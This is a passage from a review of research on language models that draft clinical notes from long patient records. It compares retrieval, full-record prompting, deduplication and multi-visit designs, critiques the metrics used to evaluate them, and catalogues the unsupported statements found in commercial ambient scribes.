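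They also list prices from September 2026: $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $0.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those rates, reading the average Stanford record once costs about $4.65 with Astra or $0.35 with Flash, and reading a selection of 7,000 tokens costs seven cents or half a cent. ChatEHR queries cost $0.16 on average, which suggests that users often load less than the full record or that the tool uses cheaper models. Most ChatEHR answers arrived in under 20 seconds. For large records the wait reached 50 seconds, and the software spent two-thirds of that time assembling the record.

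### Facts in the middle of a long input

As a model writes, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token influences the next one. Tokens near the beginning and end of a long input tend to get more weight than those in between, which results in what researchers call the "lost in the middle" effect. In the best-known test, which used general questions over several documents, accuracy dropped by 15 to 25 percentage points when the answer was in the middle.

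Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, looked for the same effect in patient records. The data came from MedAlign, which has 983 instructions with clinicians' reference answers, about 275 Stanford patients whose records average 78,000 tokens. Basu located the answers to 270 questions on the patients' timelines, which gave 366 labelled positions, and scored the responses of six older models (three versions of GPT-4 and three small open models). Structured values had to match exactly. For free text, the score was the share of words the response and the reference had in common.

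Accuracy was highest, at 59.5% (95% interval 46.3 to 71.0), for answers 20–30% of the way along the timeline and lowest, at 37.6% (23.2 to 52.5), for answers 70–80% of the way along. The gap is 21.9 points (interval 17.7 to 45.2).

That gap exaggerates the effect of position. Basu compared the best of ten groups with the worst, and some gap would appear even if position made no difference. The worst group also lies outside the middle, which Basu defines as 30–70% of the timeline. Accuracy in the middle averaged 43.2%, only 2.0 points below the 45.2% average elsewhere. Basu also measured position in the patient's timeline rather than in the prompt. The average record was more than twice as long as the 32,000-token window of the GPT-4 versions, so some facts may never have reached the model. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy varied across the record, but not that attention caused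 the variation.

### Distraction

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy wherever the answer appears. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, gave models either all of a patient's notes or only those known to contain the answer. On open-ended questions about records of more than 8,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 62.5 out of 100 with all the notes and 74.2 with only the relevant ones. In practice nobody knows in advance which notes are relevant, but the model scored almost as high, 73.5, with 15 passages found by a combined word and embedding search. The same model graded the answers, so the differences are more informative than the scores. On multiple-choice questions the extra notes made almost no difference.

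*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz et al., October 2026) reports a similar comparison with four small open models. The models were asked 1,000 questions about 100 synthetic patient histories, which averaged 35,000 tokens and 29.5 hospital admissions. They received either as much of the full history as fitted or up to 7,000 tokens of selected material. With a mix of retrieved passages and extracted facts, they correctly answered an average of 63.1% of the answerable questions, compared with 44.8% with the full history. Much of that difference comes from one model, Mistral, which returned a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when given the full history. Without Mistral, the averages are 61.8% and 57.4%.

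Another 286 questions rested on a false premise that the models should have rejected. They did so 30.9% of the time with the mixed selection and 14.8% with the full history. Without Mistral, this gap is also slightly smaller (25.4% and 14.0%). A note template can raise the same problem, since a heading such as "Family history" can lead a model to write something even when the record contains no family history.

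Giving the model only the newest material is simpler than searching. Akinrele and colleagues found that this worked when the evidence was recent. One model, Qwen3 8B, answered 83.8% of questions correctly when the evidence was at most two admissions from the end of the history. When it was 21 or more admissions back, accuracy fell to 36.1%, compared with 61.1% for the mixed selection. Very large prompts can have the same weakness. In their BRIE tests, Cahoon and colleagues filled some prompts with up to 180,000 tokens, working backwards from the newest note, so the oldest notes were left out first.

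### High recall and few correct answers

In a second experiment, Basu measured retrieval and answers separately on 83 MedAlign instructions from 74 patients. Each method selected 20 sentences from the record and added the five most recent events. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, then wrote an answer, and a larger model judged it against the reference evidence.

| Method | Found a sentence sharing a word with the reference answer | Found a sentence matching the evidence in meaning | Correct answers |
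|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 98.8% | 45.8% | 2.4% |
| Embedding search | 94.0% | 39.8% | 2.4% |
| BM25 with a trained reranker | 96.4% | 38.6% | 1.2% |
| Basu's trained filter | 34.9% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Start of the record, no search | – | – | 3.6% |

Basu reports that BM25 found the gold evidence sentence for 98.8% of instructions, but a sentence counted as a match if it shared just one word of four or more letters with the reference answer. If the answer was "Lisinopril 10 mg daily", any sentence containing "daily" would count. When Basu had a second model check whether a selected sentence implied the evidence or followed from it, BM25's recall fell to 45.8%, or 38 of the 83 instructions.

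The model answered none of those 38 correctly. It did little better when Basu gave it only the gold sentence and the five recent events, answering 10.8% correctly. Finding the evidence was therefore not the main obstacle, since the model usually failed even when given it. The other sentences lowered accuracy further, which rose from 2.4% to 12.0% when the model received one BM25 sentence instead of 20. Basu read the 81 BM25 failures and classed 64% as plausible answers drawn from the wrong sentence.

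A loose test of relevance can therefore inflate recall, and even a strict one doesn't measure how much misleading text the search also returned or whether the model can use the results. Recall is still worth measuring, since Ali and colleagues got far more correct answers when the search had found the right chunk.

Basu's own filter, a small program trained to score sentences against the question, is harder to interpret. According to the word test, answers were correct in 25.0% of cases where the filter had missed the evidence and 22.2% of cases where the filter had found it. Basu concludes that sentences suited to the question matter more than the gold sentence. Alternatively, the judge may have accepted some answers that the selected text did not support. No clinician reviewed the answers, so the experiment can't settle this.

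With 83 instructions, each correct answer adds 1.2 percentage points. The retrieval-only methods got one or two answers right and the model got three right without a search, which is too few to rank these methods. The interval for Basu's filter, 17% to 35%, does not overlap BM25's, 0% to 6%, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. For the 30 instructions with answers in the middle of the record, the intervals do overlap. The experiment also did not test whole records, because the no-search condition stopped at 16,384 tokens, about a fifth of the average record.

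### Drafting from hospital records

Those studies tested models on questions about records. In *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) had models write discharge summaries and the assessment and plan for daily progress notes, using records of MIMIC-III stays longer than 72 hours. The models also predicted diagnoses from structured Stanford data.

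Kruse and colleagues compared three methods on open models of the time with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In direct generation, the model received the whole input; in retrieval, it received selected chunks; and in step-by-step prompting, it listed the main clinical events before writing the text. They scored the drafts with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the longest series of words that a draft shares, in the same order, with the clinician's text.

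For discharge summaries, retrieval raised the scores of three of the four models that used it. Llama 3's score rose the most, from 11.8 to 15.9, while Mistral's fell from 16.3 to 15.0. However, these inputs were short, covering only the last 24 or 48 hours of the stay and averaging 500 and 1,940 tokens. The inputs for progress notes were longer, reaching nearly 10,000 tokens by the fourth day.

| Model | Method | No earlier notes | Previous day's note | All earlier notes |
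|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Direct | 17.7 | 26.1 | 23.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Retrieval | 17.2 | 29.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Direct | 16.6 | 33.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieval | 15.5 | 22.1 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Direct | 15.2 | 20.7 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Retrieval | 15.6 | 25.4 | 25.4 |

Including the previous day's note raised every score, and adding earlier notes helped little or not at all. Some of that gain may come from copying. Clinicians reuse much of the previous day's text, so a model that repeats yesterday's plan will share many words with the clinician's note for today, even if the plan is outdated.

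Step-by-step prompting did not consistently improve results. It lowered Mistral's score for the hospital course section from 12.3 to 10.0. In the prediction task, Qwen reached 96% accuracy for coeliac disease because almost no patients had it, but it identified none of those who did. Qwen took 18 to 20 minutes per progress note with retrieval and about 10 without it.

One emergency physician compared ten pairs of Qwen discharge summaries and found slightly fewer hallucinations in those written with retrieval. The model kept outdated or disproven diagnoses with both methods. Models in 2026 are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what current products can do.

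### Change over time and searching in steps

Retrieving selected passages can break up a sequence of events. AlMannaa and colleagues sorted 185 questions about longer records by type. Overall, retrieval won 48% of the comparisons and the full record won 42%. But on the 41 questions about changes over time, the full record won 54% and retrieval 37%, and a hospital course summary consists largely of such changes.

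Letting the model search the record in steps may combine the advantages of selecting passages and reading the whole record. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) compared such a system with full-record prompting and two kinds of retrieval, measuring agreement with experts' consensus answers about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The stepwise system's agreement was 1.0 percentage point higher than the full-record method's on the simplest questions and 9.4 points higher on the most complex, where it reached 65.1%. From the shortest records to the longest, agreement fell by 7.1 points for the stepwise system and 19.6 for the full-record method. The group with the longest records had only ten patients, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

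*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark published in September, includes a task that requires evidence from across a long record. All three models scored 0.10 to 0.18 higher when they chose what to look up than when the full chart was in the prompt. The BRIE tests showed, however, that stepwise searching doesn't always help. In *Synthetic Hospital*, smaller models did worse over long series of steps, even when the evidence was available.

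### Tracing a statement to its source

With retrieval, software can number each passage and ask the model to cite the numbers. Akinrele and colleagues did this and compared the cited admissions with those that contained the evidence. With retrieved passages, 87.5% of answers had at least one valid citation, but on average only 48.7% of the cited admissions were correct. With the full history, the figures were 44.9% and 22.0%, although Mistral's failed answers may have lowered them. A shorter list of sources is also easier for a clinician to check.

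### Removing repeated text

A compromise is to keep the whole record but delete repeated text. TRACE, a program by Cahoon and colleagues, does this. Epic's databases log which templates and earlier notes supplied text to a note, but not which words, so TRACE finds them by looking for the longest passage that the source and the note share. It then does the same with the text on either side, ignoring matches shorter than 50 characters. It deletes template text and keeps only the first occurrence of copied text. For notes without logs, a second step treats a sentence or paragraph of at least 50 characters as template text if it appears in the records of more than five patients. If it recurs in one patient's record, TRACE keeps only the first occurrence.

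In the sample of 1,000 patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. Two physicians, who did not know how the passages had been chosen, judged that clinicians had typed only 0.3% to 6.6% of the template text TRACE marked. On MIMIC-III, which has no copying logs, TRACE removed 12% of the text.

The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts from the original and the shortened notes, such as whether a patient had a certain condition. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 1, rose by 0.004 for liver transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for obstetric patients. Both changes were well within the 0.05 loss they accepted, although they set that limit after seeing the first results. They estimate that a hospital of Stanford's size making one query per encounter would save $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three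 years, depending on the model.

In the warfarin example, TRACE would delete the September copy and keep the March line, but only if the copied passage had at least 50 characters. It would miss a phrase as short as "on warfarin". Like any method that keeps the oldest copy, it would also delete a later record of a real restart written in the same words.

Deleting templates carries a different risk, because a stock sentence such as "Lungs clear, no wheeze, normal breathing effort" may appear in thousands of records and still be a finding about this patient. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE may remove relevant findings like this. They tested fact extraction and prediction, but not whether a draft written from the shortened record would lack normal findings that a clinician expects. Even after the cuts, the average record in their sample would have about 245,000 tokens, so a model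 with a 128,000-token window would still need a search or a summary first.

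## Writing the note and carrying history across visits

After gathering evidence from a search or from the whole record, a tool must put it in a prompt with a format for the note and rules about what the model may write. For a returning patient, the prompt also needs some account of earlier visits. Designers handle that history in different ways, and their choices determine which old facts and errors can reach the new draft.

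### From evidence to prompt

CLI-RAG sorts the retrieved chunks by note type, then by section, then by position within the section. It puts a label before each chunk to show its source, such as "progress notes, Assessment, chunk 2".

The label in Keerthana and Gupta's example contains no date. This hardly matters if all the chunks come from one day, but over a longer stay a consultation from day four could appear above a nursing note from day one, with nothing to show the model which was newer. For the invented patient on warfarin, a model that receives only "on warfarin" and "warfarin stopped after a bleed" cannot determine which is current. Adding "March 13" and "June 19" to the labels would let it identify the current one. The copied line in the September 15 note would still mislead the model unless the label also gave the date of the first note containing the same sentence.

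The template goes below the evidence. Keerthana and Gupta ask for the four SOAP headings and instruct the model to use only the retrieved content. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) gives the full text of a similar prompt for drafting notes from a conversation. Faisal tells the model not to infer, guess or add normal examination findings, and to write "No information provided" under any heading the conversation does not cover. The ban on normal findings guards against stock phrases such as "lungs clear".

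Other recent prompts prohibit particular errors. A prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) requires the model to preserve every "possible" and "cannot be excluded" in the source and to leave negated findings negated. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) bans stock phrases such as "continue to monitor" from the plan unless the clinician and patient discussed that action. In *AegisVox* (2026), software splits the conversation into numbered claims. The model must then cite at least one number for each item in the note and copy the supporting quotation exactly, so a simple text comparison can detect an altered quotation.

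Rules that limit a model to evidence in the record suit some parts of a SOAP note better than others. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2024), in *Toward Relieving Clinician Burden by Automatically Generating Progress Notes*, argue that the subjective part has to come from the conversation with the patient and that software can copy most of the objective part straight from the chart. They therefore asked models to write only the assessment and plan. But these parts depend most on the clinician's own thinking. If the record contains no decision about today's treatment, a model that follows the rules can only repeat yesterday's plan or leave a gap, because anything else would be unsupported.

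### DENSE: one visit after another

CLI-RAG deals mainly with single visits. Keerthana and Gupta built DENSE to write a series of notes for the same patient. For the first visit, it retrieves chunks from that visit's documents and condenses them into a chronological summary, from which the model writes the note. For each later visit, it does the same but adds a summary of the ongoing problems, treatments and follow-up plans in the note it wrote for the previous visit.

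In the warfarin example, DENSE's March draft would list the drug, and the June prompt would contain a summary of that draft alongside the hospital's documents about the bleed. A good June draft would record that the doctors stopped warfarin. In September, the model would receive the September evidence, including the copied line "on warfarin", and a summary of the June draft. It could recognise the conflict only if that summary mentioned the stop, because DENSE does not go back to the June documents. The paper's abstract mentions retrieval from prior visits, but the prompts described in the paper include earlier visits only through this summary.

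This design keeps the prompt short however long the history becomes, but an old fact reaches the current note only if every draft and summary in between includes it. If each visit preserved 95% of the facts that still mattered, about 60% would be left after ten visits. Errors can also pass from draft to draft. In a hospital, a clinician would correct and sign each note before it was used to write the next one, but DENSE uses its own unreviewed drafts.

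Summarizing the evidence before writing the note adds another step where facts can be lost. Soni and Demner-Fushman had to summarize chart data because an average of 1,475 rows accumulated between notes, and they limited their models to about 2,000 tokens. In a sample of 30 cases, only 13 of the summaries by Biomistral, a small medical model, contained anything relevant to the new note, compared with 24 by Mixtral, a larger general model. The summaries sometimes included routine vital signs but left out the glucose readings of a patient with diabetes. Current models would do better and can take in far more text, but anything a summary omits is still missing when the model writes the note.

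It is also unclear how much time passes between DENSE's "visits". Keerthana and Gupta tested it on patients with 10 to 57 visits each. In the same MIMIC-III database, patients average only 1.38 hospital admissions, according to *Toward Cohort Intelligence* (2023), and few visits have a progress note. It would be surprising to find dozens of patients with at least ten admissions that each have a progress note. Keerthana and Gupta's data table identifies each visit by an admission number and a date, so many of the visits may be successive days of one stay. In that case, DENSE mostly carried one day's problems into the next day's note, which is easier than carrying a decision across three months.

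### Comparison with clinicians' notes

Keerthana and Gupta evaluated DENSE and CLI-RAG in the same way, on 56 MIMIC-III patients with 1,108 visits. For each visit, they had a model draft a progress note from the other documents and compared it with the clinician's note. They used two open models, Llama 3 70B and the much smaller Mistral 7B. The published DENSE scores are identical to CLI-RAG's Llama scores, so the two papers probably describe the same run.

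BLEU and ROUGE measure shared wording, here on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU is based on the sequences of one to four words in the draft that also occur in the clinician's note. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs, and ROUGE-L is the longest-series measure that Kruse and colleagues used. Semantic similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two notes.

| Measure | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
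|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | 27.4 | 17.8 |
| ROUGE-2 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 11.0 | 6.8 |
| Semantic similarity of draft and clinician's note | 0.740 | 0.751 |
| Similarity of consecutive drafts | 0.877 | 0.825 |
| Similarity of consecutive clinicians' notes | 0.807 | 0.913 |
| Temporal alignment ratio | 1.089 | 0.904 |
| Drafts preferred to the clinician's note by a Mistral model | 96% | 93.5% |

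Keerthana and Gupta attribute the low BLEU and ROUGE scores to paraphrase, which is plausible because clinicians write in clipped phrases and models tend to write full sentences. But the scores could also be low because the drafts covered different facts, and BLEU and ROUGE can't distinguish the two explanations because they only compare wording.

The DENSE paper interprets the semantic similarity of 0.740 between its Llama drafts and the clinicians' notes as strong agreement in content. However, consecutive notes by the clinicians had a similarity of 0.807, so copying the clinician's previous note would have come closer to today's note than the Llama drafts did. This comparison is a little unfair to DENSE, which is meant for visits that have no clinician's note to copy, but it shows that a similarity of 0.74 is weak evidence of agreement in content when two notes concern the same patient.

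Soni and Demner-Fushman compared copying the previous note's assessment and plan word for word with drafts by the language model Biomistral, using 7,089 pairs of consecutive notes from 1,616 MIMIC-III patients. Copying scored 42.1 on ROUGE-L and Biomistral scored 11.5. On a measure of shared medical concepts, copying scored 55.5 and Biomistral 19.6, even though the copied text contained no new information. They concluded that an evaluation should ideally measure whether a draft includes the changes since the last note, which their automatic scores did not.

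Keerthana and Gupta's other checks are weak evidence of accuracy. Every draft had all four SOAP sections, as the template required. Mistral 7B, which had written one of the two sets of drafts, cast the preference votes based on structure, fluency and completeness. A fluent note with an invented diagnosis could win on all three. The Llama drafts were also about 20% longer than the clinicians' notes, which may well have made them seem more complete. Neither paper had a clinician check the drafts for errors. The DENSE paper lists safeguards against hallucination as future work, and Keerthana and Gupta describe CLI-RAG as a research prototype that is not ready for live clinical decisions.

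### The temporal alignment ratio

Keerthana and Gupta introduced the temporal alignment ratio to measure how well the notes hang together over time. For each patient, they compute the cosine similarity of each note with the next one and take the average. They do this once for the drafts and once for the clinicians' notes, then divide:

$$\text{temporal alignment ratio}=\frac{\text{mean similarity of consecutive drafts}}{\text{mean similarity of consecutive clinicians' notes}}$$

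With the Llama averages, this is 0.877 / 0.807, or about 1.087. The published value is slightly higher, at 1.089, perhaps because it is an average of the patients' individual ratios. They interpret a value above 1 as better continuity than clinicians achieve.

A system that repeated its last note word for word would score even higher. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1, so its ratio would be 1 / 0.807, or about 1.24. That is the highest possible score against this baseline, even though the system would never record anything new. A program that wrote the same stock note for every patient would get the same score.

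The measure can also penalise a correct note. Suppose the clinicians' March and June notes for the warfarin patient have a similarity of 0.6, because the bleed changed so much, and their June and September notes have a similarity of 0.9, for an average of 0.75. If a system missed the bleed, both of its similarities might be 0.9, for a ratio of 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. A system that recorded the bleed as fully as the clinicians did would probably score about 1.

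A ratio above 1 can also have harmless causes. Clinicians' notes differ partly because different people wrote them, with different abbreviations and habits, while one model writes every draft in the same style. Including a summary of the last draft in the prompt should also make consecutive drafts more alike, whether the summary contains useful history or outdated plans. The ratio combines all of these effects, so it can't show whether the drafts described the patient's course correctly.

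Mistral's ratio was 0.904, below the clinicians' level, although the CLI-RAG paper concludes that both models outperformed real notes. The baseline also changed, from 0.807 for Llama to 0.913 for Mistral, even though the clinicians' notes for the same 56 patients should have the same similarity whichever model is tested. Swapping the baselines would lower Llama's ratio to 0.96 and raise Mistral's to 1.02. Keerthana and Gupta do not explain the difference, and until it is explained, the claim that either model beat the clinicians depends on which baseline is used.

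### Evidence from later in the stay

A fair test of a drafting system should use only documents that existed when the clinician wrote the note. In the DENSE data, each row combines the documents of one admission, and the possible sources include discharge summaries, which describe the whole stay. If the prompt for the second day's note included a discharge summary, the model could write down a diagnosis that the doctors made on the fifth day.

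Whether this happened depends on what the visit date in CLI-RAG's search filter means. If it is the day the clinician wrote the note, the discharge summary could appear only in prompts for its own date. Even then, the software could not tell whether the summary came before or after that day's progress note, because MIMIC-III gives discharge summaries a date but no time, according to MIMIC's *The noteevents table*. The same is true of reports on electrocardiograms and heart ultrasounds. If the visit date covers the whole admission, every draft could draw on the summary. Neither paper describes a cut-off time, so the scores may partly reflect information that would not yet exist when a clinician used the tool at the bedside.

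Other researchers explicitly limit the information the model receives. Soni and Demner-Fushman gave their models the previous note and only the chart data recorded between that note and the next. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for inventing realistic patient histories, gives the model a list of events up to the current one.

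### Stricter rules for old information

*A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedNotes, a system that keeps history under much tighter control. The researchers, who work at Optum AI, part of the American company UnitedHealth Group, built it to produce artificial notes for training other models, not for clinicians to sign. MedNotes starts from structured data only (diagnoses, medications, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs). The researchers first translate the codes into words, and GPT-4.1 then writes a SOAP note from the current encounter and up to two prior ones.

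Their prompt has eleven rules, several of them about time. The model may use prior encounters only as supporting context and must mark every historical reference as historical. It must treat continuing medication cautiously and never infer when a drug was started. It must base the assessment on the current encounter and may not infer findings that are missing from the data. Under these rules, the model could write a March entry for warfarin as "warfarin was on the medication list on March 13" but not as "on warfarin since March", which adds a start date and implies that the treatment continues.

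DENSE carries forward a summary of its own last draft, whereas MedNotes uses the recorded data from the two prior encounters. A mistake in the text of one MedNotes draft therefore can't carry over into the next, though a wrong medication entry in the record still can. The two-encounter limit can also leave out important history. If the warfarin patient had two visits about a sore knee after the June bleed, the prompt for the next note would not include the bleed unless someone had recorded it again.

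The researchers also tested windows of zero, one, two and five prior encounters. Longer windows made the notes only slightly more complete and appeared to increase the risk of carrying old facts forward. In a pilot with 30 patients, they compared the two most recent encounters with the two most similar to the current one. With recent encounters, 26 of the 30 notes (87%) passed the system's checks, compared with 18 (60%) with similar ones. Average factual accuracy was 98% and 86%, respectively. The pilot was small, and similarity was a simple count of overlapping data, so a better search might close the gap. Still, the result fits the warfarin example, in which similarity also favoured the wrong passages.

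Separate evaluators check each MedNotes draft against the data. A draft passes if it has a factual accuracy of at least 0.95, covers at least 90% of the clinically significant items, scores at least 0.67 for consistency between its sections and contains no critical hallucination. If it fails, the generator receives comments on each section and a list of correct passages to keep, then writes a new draft. After three failed rounds, MedNotes returns no note.

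Fatehi and colleagues ran this process on 1,485 encounters from 100 patients in EHRSHOT, a public collection of de-identified records. The first draft passed in 69.4% of cases, and revision raised the total to 91.4%. The system discarded the other 128 notes. Revision fixed some kinds of problems more often than others.

| Reason the first draft failed | Drafts | Passed after revision |
|---|---|---|
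| Critical hallucination | 39 | 87.2% |
| Low factual accuracy | 158 | 78.5% |
| Several failures at once | 125 | 71.2% |
| Inconsistent sections | 116 | 61.2% |
| Missing items | 16 | 50.0% |

Invented claims were the easiest to fix, presumably because the model only has to delete them. Missing items were the hardest, although 16 drafts are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

The pass rate measures agreement between automated components. The evaluators that wrote the comments also decided whether the revised note was good enough, so an error they did not recognise would remain after all three rounds. If factual accuracy is the share of claims that the data support, the threshold would also let a note with 40 claims pass with two unsupported ones, as long as neither counted as critical. One practising physician informally reviewed a small number of notes and found them readable and faithful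 to the source but often sparse. Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee a clinically useful note.

Two of the rules would also cause trouble in real notes. One requires the model to include all the structured evidence from the current encounter, which is sensible for training data but would produce the bloated notes that clinicians already complain about. The other requires a plan that is grounded in the evidence and never empty. A model can't do both when the data contain no plan, so Faisal's "No information provided" is safer.

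The exact wording of the rules mattered a good deal. During development, the researchers tried four versions of the prompt on 155 encounters. The share of first drafts that passed ranged from 45% to 65%, and the second version did worse than the first. Each encounter took 77 seconds and cost about 10 cents, nearly 8 of which went to the evaluators that checked the drafts.

### Medical knowledge as guidance

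A retrieval system can also search for general medical knowledge instead of facts about the patient. *Leaps Beyond the Seen* (Ting, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for discharge instructions, the advice a patient takes home. Its system, ReinRAG, writes them using only what was known before admission: allergies, the main complaint and the history of the present illness. Because this information predates the treatment, the model has to predict much of the content.

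ReinRAG searches a knowledge graph, a network of about 443,000 medical concepts joined by relations such as "focus of". It starts from the patient's symptoms and follows a path from concept to concept. At each step, a small neural network chooses whether to stay within the current category, such as disorders, or jump to another, such as procedures. The neural network learned by trial and error on 3,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. A path earned a reward if it contained concepts from the real instructions or was close to them in meaning. ReinRAG adds the ten paths it finds for a patient to the prompt, along with the patient's details.

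On 1,000 test cases, drafts by Mistral 7B contained 34.2% of the medical concepts in the real instructions when the model had no paths, and 40.7% when it had them. A simpler search, which added the concepts most similar to the patient's details, lowered the 34.2% to 33.3%. So choosing the paths well helped the model predict what would come up during the stay.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Reported precision was about 99% both with and without the paths, which would normally mean that almost every concept in the drafts was right. Yet the drafts and the real instructions shared only about 6% of all the concepts that appeared in either. With 99% precision and 41% recall, that overlap would have to be about 40%, so the precision figure must measure something narrower. The overlap was slightly lower with the paths (6.4%) than without them (7.0%), which suggests that the drafts gained irrelevant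 concepts as well as correct ones. Two medical professionals who reviewed 20 cases preferred the ReinRAG drafts and found relatively few wrong diagnoses, but noted occasional errors and omissions.

Ting and colleagues present the drafts as an early reference for clinicians, which is a reasonable use. In a clinical note, the same technique would conflict with the evidence-only rule. A path from breathlessness to a likely treatment may be sound medicine, but if nobody gave the treatment, a sentence reporting it is unsupported. It would also be harder for a reviewer to catch because it is plausible.

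### Reasoning before writing

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, which helps with diagnosis questions and other medical tests. Faisal tested whether reasoning also improves clinical notes, using GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, which all let users turn it off. Each model wrote SOAP notes for 326 conversations, with and without reasoning. The conversations came from three collections, one synthetic and two in which people acted out consultations.

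In half of the tests, the prompt also contained another conversation and its finished note as an example. Faisal calls this retrieval-augmented generation, but the example only showed the style to follow and contained nothing about the patient's history, so the prompt included a rule against copying facts from it.

The main score is the average of seven automatic measures of similarity to a reference note, on a scale of 0 to 1.

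| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | No reasoning, with example | Reasoning, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.454 | 0.527 | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.517 | 0.506 |

Reasoning lowered all three models' scores, but only GPT-5.4's fell by much. The style example helped a little. Two language models graded the notes from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.4's grades also fell when it reasoned, from 4.1 to 3.3 with one grader and from 4.7 to 3.6 with the other.

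The size of the drop depends partly on how Faisal averaged the results. Each of the three collections has equal weight, although one has only ten test conversations. GPT-5.4 lost the most on that one (0.088), compared with 0.033 on the 250 synthetic conversations. Weighting every conversation equally would reduce the overall loss from 0.061 to about 0.041, but the loss appeared in all three collections. Faisal did not have clinicians grade the notes or analyse the SOAP sections separately, so it is unclear whether reasoning led GPT-5.4 to add unsupported statements, leave facts out or just move further from the reference wording.

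Kruse and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from step-by-step prompting on hospital records. A plausible explanation is that writing a note from a single conversation mostly requires selecting and faithfully condensing what was said, and a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to add its own inferences. Drafting from a long record differs because the model may have to decide whether a September medication line is a new prescription or a copy of an old one. Extra reasoning might be worthwhile for conflicts of this kind, but Faisal's conversations contained none because they came without earlier notes.

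## Statements the evidence does not support

Keerthana and Gupta, Faisal, and Fatehi and colleagues all instructed their models to write only what the evidence supports. Models do not always comply. An invented allergy and a drug listed as current months after the patient stopped it are both unsupported, but only the first is likely to become rarer when the model can read the patient's record.

Two studies provide most of the documented examples of unsupported statements. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 notes sentence by sentence. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial ambient scribes. In both studies, the software had access only to the consultation, not to earlier records.

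### How an unsupported statement arises

The table sorts these statements by cause. The warfarin example is hypothetical, and the others are errors that Fox and colleagues found in the three products they call Scribes A, B and C. The last column is partly inferred, because neither study tested the same tool with and without a record.

| Cause | Example | Effect of access to earlier records |
|---|---|---|
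| Invention | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand | Prevents many cases, since the record holds the name and sex |
| Outdated fact written as current | A patient who stopped warfarin in June is "on warfarin" in September | Adds most of them |
| History written up as examination | The note of a telephone consultation contains examination findings | Adds a source of error: findings from earlier examinations |
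| Changed severity or size | A dose of up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets becomes one | Prevents some, if the prescription is in the record |
| Lost hedging | An ECG (heart tracing) that reception still has to arrange appears as done | Mixed: orders show what took place, but an old suspicion can become a diagnosis |
| Withdrawn plan recorded as done | The clinician changes from a thumb splint to a wrist brace, and the note has the splint applied | Mixed: orders help, but old notes contain abandoned plans |
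| Another person's or visit's fact | The maternal grandmother's breast cancer becomes the mother's | Prevents some family mix-ups, adds facts from other visits |
| Reversed finding | The examination finds swollen, red knees, and the note records no swelling or redness | Little direct effect |

Invented statements tend to appear where the software missed part of the conversation. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

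A model can also invent a link between two true facts. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records* describes an AI summary that wrongly attributed an increase in metformin, a diabetes drug, to worsening control of the disease. In the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had repeated the blood test yet. A reviewer who looked up each fact separately would have found the drug, the increase and the diabetes in the record, but not the stated reason.

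Two of the three scribes wrote up examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that this was when they would do an examination but that it was impossible by phone, yet Scribe C described the patient's rash under a physical examination heading. Later readers take that section as a record of what a clinician saw. In another case, a patient had measured their temperature at home as 37°C, and the note listed it among the measured vital signs as 13.7°C.

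A drafted note can change how serious something is, or drop the clinician's hedging, and still name the right subject, which makes these errors easy to miss. In one consultation, the clinician gave sudden weight gain as a reason to seek urgent contact, but Scribe A attached it to the instruction for booking a routine appointment. In another, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescribed. Fox and colleagues found 46 errors in which a planned test or one of several options was recorded as done or ordered. On their severity scale, 44 of these were critical, meaning the error would plausibly change treatment or safety.

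The thumb splint error is of a type missing from the published schemes Fox and colleagues worked from. The clinician said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", a spica being a kind of splint, and Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied". The model treated a retracted remark as the decision. It had not invented the words, which were in the transcript, or reversed a denial. All 11 findings of this type come from a single consultation, so they don't establish how common the error is.

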